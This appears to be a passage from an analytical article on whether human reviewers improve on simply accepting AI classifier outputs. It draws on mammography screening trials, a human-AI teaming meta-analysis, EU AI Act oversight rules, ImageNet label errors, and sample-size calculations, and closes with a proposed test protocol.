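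Clinical trials have had better results, but most tested whether AI helps radiologists rather than whether radiologists improve on AI alone. In the Swedish trial MASAI, which enrolled about 106,000 women, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read most of them and two read the riskiest, with the AI's marks as an aid. Results published in 2025 showed that this approach detected 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. Results from early 2026 showed that slightly fewer cancers were found between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This is good evidence for giving radiologists AI, but the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show what the radiologists added.

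One earlier Swedish study comes closer. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found:

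| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

A radiologist and the AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone. The radiologist served as a second detector, who could add cases to the discussion but not remove them. Even under "AI alone", radiologists made the final decision on every flagged case. The study supports independent reading followed by discussion, but it doesn't show whether having a doctor review each of the AI's verdicts would improve them.

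### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared each team with the better of the two working alone. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference by the spread of the results, which gives Hedges' *g*.

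On average, teams of a person and an algorithm did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than people alone, by 0.64. Both results are consistent with the face-matching table, in which people did better with the algorithm's help but still worse than the algorithm alone.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. The break-even formula predicts this pattern for people who give the machine's answers too little weight, because their break-even accuracy is then close to their own accuracy. The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone when they chose between given options, as a person checking labels does, and tended to do better when they created something,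 such as a text.

A pooled average can't show whether a human check would help in a particular case. The experiments ranged from medical diagnosis to the detection of fake reviews, and many gave people advice without asking them to accept or reject an output. The comparison is also demanding, since an organisation doesn't always know beforehand whether its staff or its software is better. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and image classifiers have improved since then while people have not, so more tasks now fall into the group where the AI is stronger and the team does worse than the AI alone.

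Berger and colleagues found a reluctance to accept good advice, which may explain part of a team's loss. The loss therefore doesn't prove that the team's human member had nothing to contribute.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in medicine, policing, border control and education. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to competent people.

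A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, which means picking people out at a distance by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such systems until December 2027 at the latest.

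The experiments give these rules only partial support. Participants who know an algorithm's exact accuracy still overrule its correct answers and accept its wrong ones, so awareness is a weak remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the provider has the duty to make people aware, while the organisation that uses the system controls workload, time pressure and incentives. A breach would also be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer.

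The two-person rule has a clearer effect. If two people with the rates from the 2024 face-matching study judged independently, and an identification stood only if both confirmed it, they would stop about 80% of false identifications, compared with 56% for one person. They would also reject 13% of correct ones, compared with 7%. That tradeoff is sensible where a false identification can lead to a wrongful arrest. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because two people tend to be fooled by the same faces.

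### Reasons for a check other than average accuracy

The law and most organisations have goals beyond maximising the number of correct outputs. Gaube and colleagues define how effective oversight is by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A check that lowers accuracy can meet this standard if the errors it catches are much worse than the ones it adds.

How much worse a missed error must be than a false rejection to justify a human check depends on the algorithm's accuracy. With the rates from the 2024 study and an algorithm that is right 95% of the time, a check is worthwhile if a missed error is at least 2.3 times as bad. If the algorithm is right 99.9% of the time, as the best now are on high-quality photographs, a missed error must be about 120 times as bad. Letting an impostor through a border may well be that much worse than making a genuine traveller wait for a second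 look.

People can also notice when an image is of a kind the machine should not be judging. Howard and colleagues give the example of someone who holds up a photograph to deceive a camera. The algorithm may correctly match the face in the photograph, while a guard sees a person holding a picture. Such cases hardly appear in experiments with prepared pairs of faces, so the scores above do not reflect people's ability to catch them. Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for a person taking over because the machine has failed or reached the limits of its competence. Handover is a more modest aim than improving every output, and it does not require the person to review them all.

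Another reason is that someone who has been refused entry or given a diagnosis may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision and be able to reverse it. But putting a person's name on a form does not by itself provide this. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for a system but lack the means to prevent harm. An officer who has a few seconds per traveller and confirms nearly everything is in roughly that position.

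Some patterns of error are visible only across many outputs. In the study by Kokje and colleagues, FaceNet made 14 errors on 200 pairs, with 11 on the 100 pairs of Arab faces and 3 on the 100 pairs of white faces. A person checking one pair at a time could easily miss this difference, but someone reviewing a month of records could find it and have the network retrained or replaced. This kind of review doesn't overrule individual outputs, so it adds no false rejections.

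## Which accuracy, labels and sample size make the comparison informative

An experimenter can almost guarantee that people beat the trust-all rule by choosing the share of wrong outputs. If half the outputs are wrong, the rule scores 50%, and a person beats it by accepting correct labels more often than wrong ones (*h* + *r* > 1). All five groups that judged dog breeds in a 2021 study did this, but four would have scored below the rule on the classifier's natural mix of correct and wrong outputs.

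### The useful range of base accuracy

If the network is right less than half the time, rejecting everything is a better policy than accepting everything, and scores 1 − *a*. A person has to beat both of these blanket rules, and does so only if

(1 − r) / (1 − r + h) < a < r / (r + 1 − h)

The upper limit is the break-even accuracy, and the lower limit comes from the same comparison with rejecting everything. For the CHM-Corr users in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, who saw matching parts of birds, the range runs from 35% to 79%. For the kNN users, who saw whole pictures of similar birds, it runs from 41% to 90%. The table shows how many points each group would gain or lose against the better blanket rule:

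| Base accuracy | Better blanket rule | CHM-Corr users* | kNN users* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reject all (80%) | −20.0 | −34.2 |
| 50% | Either (50%) | +19.7 | +14.8 |
| 70% | Accept all (70%) | +6.2 | +7.4 |
| 80% | Accept all (80%) | −0.5 | +3.7 |
| 90% | Accept all (90%) | −7.3 | 0.0 |
| 99% | Accept all (99%) | −13.3 | −3.4 |

*Own calculation from the two groups' rates, assuming that these stay the same at every base accuracy.

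For any *h* and *r*, the gain over the better blanket rule is largest at exactly 50% accuracy, so a balanced test shows a human check at its best. A single score gives only one row of the table, and another row may rank the groups differently, as in the bird experiments. If researchers publish *h* and *r*, readers can work out the whole curve, two straight lines that meet at 50%, and find the gain for their own network. Because people may behave differently when errors are rare, it would help to measure at least one point near the accuracy of the network they will be checking.

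A very accurate network leaves people little room to improve on the trust-all rule and few errors to catch. At 99% accuracy, nobody can gain more than one percentage point, and only about a quarter of participants who judge 30 outputs will see any error. Such a test can show that people reject too many correct labels, but it gives little evidence of how well they spot wrong ones. Most of the break-even accuracies calculated for earlier experiments lie between about 70% and 90%, so the outcome is least certain for networks in that range.

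### When the answer key is wrong

Base accuracy also depends on which labels are treated as correct. The ResNet-50 in the 2022 study scored 76.1% on ImageNet's original labels and 83.0% on a corrected set. A person with a break-even accuracy of 80% should therefore check this network's outputs based on the first figure, but accept them unchecked based on the second.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced the corrected set, called ReaL ("Reassessed Labels"). Raters accepted or rejected classes that several models had proposed for each picture, so a picture can have more than one correct label. ReaL removes more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes, by the paper's estimate. Measured against ReaL, some networks were already more accurate than the original labels.

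Mistakes in the reference labels can count against participants who are right. In the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, most of the medium-difficulty pictures that nearest-neighbour users misjudged had debatable labels. One picture was officially labelled "missile" but was clearly the same as a training picture of the class the network had named. A participant who accepted the network's label got no credit. The other main cause was confusion between similar classes, such as two breeds of corgi, so better labels would not have prevented all of these errors. Even with ReaL, the 2022 study found that some participants had accepted a supposedly wrong output because the reference label was poor.

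A participant can also be marked wrong for correctly rejecting an output, when the network repeats a mistake in the answer key. According to Kisel and colleagues, almost all of ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" pictures show domestic ferrets. A ferret expert who rejected that label would be marked wrong nearly every time.

Let *u* be the share of supposedly wrong outputs that are really right, and *v* the share of supposedly correct outputs that are really wrong. If people judge these outputs as well as any others, an experiment will measure

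h(measured) = (1 − v)·h + v·(1 − r)
r(measured) = (1 − u)·r + u·(1 − h)

Label errors alone can make a clearly useful human check look worse than accepting every output. For example, a good checker might have *h* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.80, and the network a recorded accuracy of 90%. If *u* is 30% and *v* is 5%, the network's true accuracy is 88.5%, and the checker gives the right verdict on 93.3% of outputs, a gain of 4.8 points. Measured against the faulty labels, however, the checker would have an *h* of 0.91, an *r* of 0.58 and a score of 87.9%, which is 2.1 points worse than accepting everything.

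### How many recorded errors are real

These invented shares are not extreme. Kisel and colleagues had trained annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet pictures from 625 classes. For 9.5% of the pictures, the new labels exclude the original one, and another 4.3% show nothing that belongs to any ImageNet class. The paper also reports how often each model was right by both sets of labels, which makes it possible to calculate how many recorded errors and successes change sides:

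| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Recorded errors that become right* | Recorded successes that become wrong* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 41% | 5% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 47% | 5% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 57% | 6% |

*Own calculation from the published accuracies.

EVA-02's accuracy is almost the same under the old and new labels, but only because the corrections that lower it and those that raise it cancel out. Its designers trained it on ImageNet's labels, and it repeated the original label on about 61% of the pictures whose original label was ruled out by the new labels. Rejecting those outputs is correct under the new labels, but the old labels would count it as a mistake.

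The 57% figure needs some caution, because Kisel and colleagues count any answer as right if the picture shows no ImageNet class. Someone checking labels should reject any label the network gives such a picture. If all of these pictures were among EVA-02's recorded errors, only about a quarter of its other errors would become right.

The new labels aren't perfect either. Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck images where GPT-4o disagreed with a new label that had replaced the original. The annotators saw the competing labels in random order, without knowing their sources. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. When they had first given an image only one label, they discarded it about half the time.

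The same research group has since relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures. Their paper, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the pictures have more than one valid label. Some corrections took research. For example, the team traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which nobody checking labels could be expected to do, and found that it shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake.

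Wrong labels are especially common among the pictures that networks misclassify, which supply half of every balanced test. Using the new labels, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that the original label was wrong for 11% of all pictures, 28% of those that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and 61% of those that all 66 tested classifiers missed. These figures are not values of *u*, because a wrong reference label doesn't make the network's answer right. But they mean that an experimenter who collects "hard errors" from several good networks may mostly be collecting pictures with wrong labels. Guo also found that the new labels and ReaL agree on only 86% of pictures about whether the original label is right, so a careful study would report its results with both.

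*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes earlier work in which nearly half of models' apparent mistakes on ImageNet were valid alternative labels. Human reviewers could still readily identify about 40% of these apparent mistakes as errors, even for the most advanced models.

### How accurate classifiers are now

Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the 48,114 pictures that show at least one ImageNet class. EVA-02 was the most accurate, at 91.3% on the original labels and 91.4% on the new ones. The largest version of SigLIP 2, a 2025 model trained on pictures with text, reached 89.0% on the new labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from 2026, reached 77.6%. The study did not cover all current models, so others may do better.

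On the 28,685 pictures with a single new label that matches the old one, EVA-02 was right 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 80.9%. These pictures are probably the fairest test of whether a network can recognise an object, because there is little doubt about the right answer.

To improve on EVA-02, a person must be almost 11 times as likely to reject a wrong label as a correct one on the full set, and 31 times as likely on the undisputed pictures. No group in the bird experiments came close to 31. With GPT-5.4, a ratio of a little over four is enough even on the undisputed pictures, and several groups reached that. A study in 2026 can therefore still find a realistic network for which it is unclear whether a human check helps, but the best specialised classifier on everyday objects is no longer an obvious choice.

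### How many trials a small gain needs

The human filter and the trust-all rule differ only on rejected outputs, each of which is either a caught error or a false rejection. The chances of these two results are

p₁ = (1 − a)·r
p₂ = a·(1 − h)

The gain *g* is p₁ − p₂, and the number of independent trials needed to detect it is about

n = 7.85·(p₁ + p₂ − g²) / g²

The factor 7.85 applies to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists.

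Suppose the network is right 90% of the time, and a person accepts 98% of its correct outputs and rejects 30% of its wrong ones. Then p₁ is 3%, p₂ is 1.8%, and the gain is 1.2 points. Detecting this gain takes about 2,600 trials, in which the person would reject only about 125 outputs, roughly 78 wrong and 47 correct. The result depends entirely on the difference between those two counts.

The same person would need very different sample sizes with other networks:

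| Base accuracy | Gain over trust-all rule | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +14.0 points | 56 |
| 80% | +4.4 points | 300 |
| 90% | +1.2 points | 2,600 |
| 93% | +0.2 points | 54,000 |
| 97% | −1.0 points | 2,100 |
| 99% | −1.7 points | 630 |

At 50% classifier accuracy, two participants with 30 trials each would be enough to detect the difference between the two policies. Near this person's break-even accuracy of about 94%, the difference would be too small to detect in an experiment of realistic size, but it would seldom matter in practice.

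Nguyen and colleagues collected 900 to 1,050 trials for each display, a third of them with adversarial pictures, and the 2022 study collected about 1,800. If all the trials had used the natural mix, 900 would have given a 38% chance of detecting the 1.2-point gain, and 1,800 a 64% chance. A finding of "no significant difference" from a study this size is therefore weak evidence that a check is useless.

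If people accept and reject at the same rates in both settings, a balanced test needs fewer trials. In this example, it needs about 1,960 if researchers already know the base accuracy from a large set of pictures and reweight the results. A test with roughly three correct outputs for every wrong one would need about 1,610.

These numbers all assume independent trials, but each participant does many trials, and some people are stricter or more skilled than others. On dogs in 2021, scores in the group that saw only the network's confidence had a standard deviation of 11.4 points, compared with about 8.9 expected from chance alone. The variance was therefore about 1.6 times as large as expected, and the same inflation would raise the required 2,600 trials to about 4,300, or 143 people with 30 trials each. The true requirement could well be higher, because a balanced test hides differences in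 strictness that would matter much more on the natural mix. On a balanced test, a strict person's gains on wrong labels offset much of their losses on correct ones.

In 2021 about two people per display also saw each picture, and in 2022 almost three did. People who see the same picture often make the same mistake, especially when two classes look alike. Among the pictures that kNN users found most confusing in 2022, 21 users accepted the label "western gull" for a California gull. Having more people look at the same gulls would make that result more precise but wouldn't show whether it holds for other birds.

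### Which participants the score describes

Online studies need some way to exclude people who click at random, but these exclusions can raise the human filter's score without raising that of the trust-all rule, which involves no participants.

In the 2022 study, participants could take the test only if they answered every entry question correctly, ten for ImageNet and five for birds. Someone who gets each question right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. The researchers chose questions they thought any attentive person could answer, so the entry questions probably selected mainly for attention. Still, the results describe people who made no mistakes on easy cases, and a company's own staff may be less reliable late in a shift.

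The researchers then removed anyone who scored 55% or less on the main test. This is harder to justify because it selects people by the result the study is supposed to measure. If everyone guessed every answer in 30 trials each, about 29% would score above 55% by luck, and those who remained would average 61% and appear to have some skill.

The exclusions must have had little effect on this study. They reduced the number of ImageNet participants from 360 to 354 and left the number for birds at 355. If the six excluded participants averaged 50%, removing them raised the overall ImageNet score by about half a point. But that is a large part of a gain of one or two points, and in a study with more exclusions, they could account for the whole result.

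Excluding participants is reasonable if an employer would select checkers in the same way. The researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see any results, base it on separate questions, and publish every participant's score, including those of the people they excluded.

### A short protocol

A test along these lines would give a reader enough to judge whether a human filter improves on trusting every output:

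1. Use the natural mix of outputs, or draw correct and wrong outputs at random and reweight them by the base accuracy. Either way, measure the base accuracy on the same pool of pictures, since a mismatch was enough to distort the 2021 comparison.
2. Have people who don't know the network's answer recheck the reference labels, at least for its recorded errors and for the correct outputs that participants often reject.
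3. Score the trust-all rule and a confidence threshold on the same pictures as the participants, and choose the threshold on other pictures. If the base accuracy is below 50%, include the rule of rejecting everything.
4. Say what happens to a rejected output. If somebody has to replace the label, report final-label accuracy as well as verdict accuracy.
5. Publish *h* and *r* with the number of trials behind each, and plot the gain against base accuracy.
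6. Calculate uncertainty intervals by resampling whole participants and whole pictures, because resampling single trials makes the intervals too narrow.
7. Record the time per decision. Nguyen and colleagues told participants to expect about 50 minutes for 45 pictures, or roughly a minute each. At that speed, a gain of 1.2 points would cost about 83 minutes of work for each additional right verdict.
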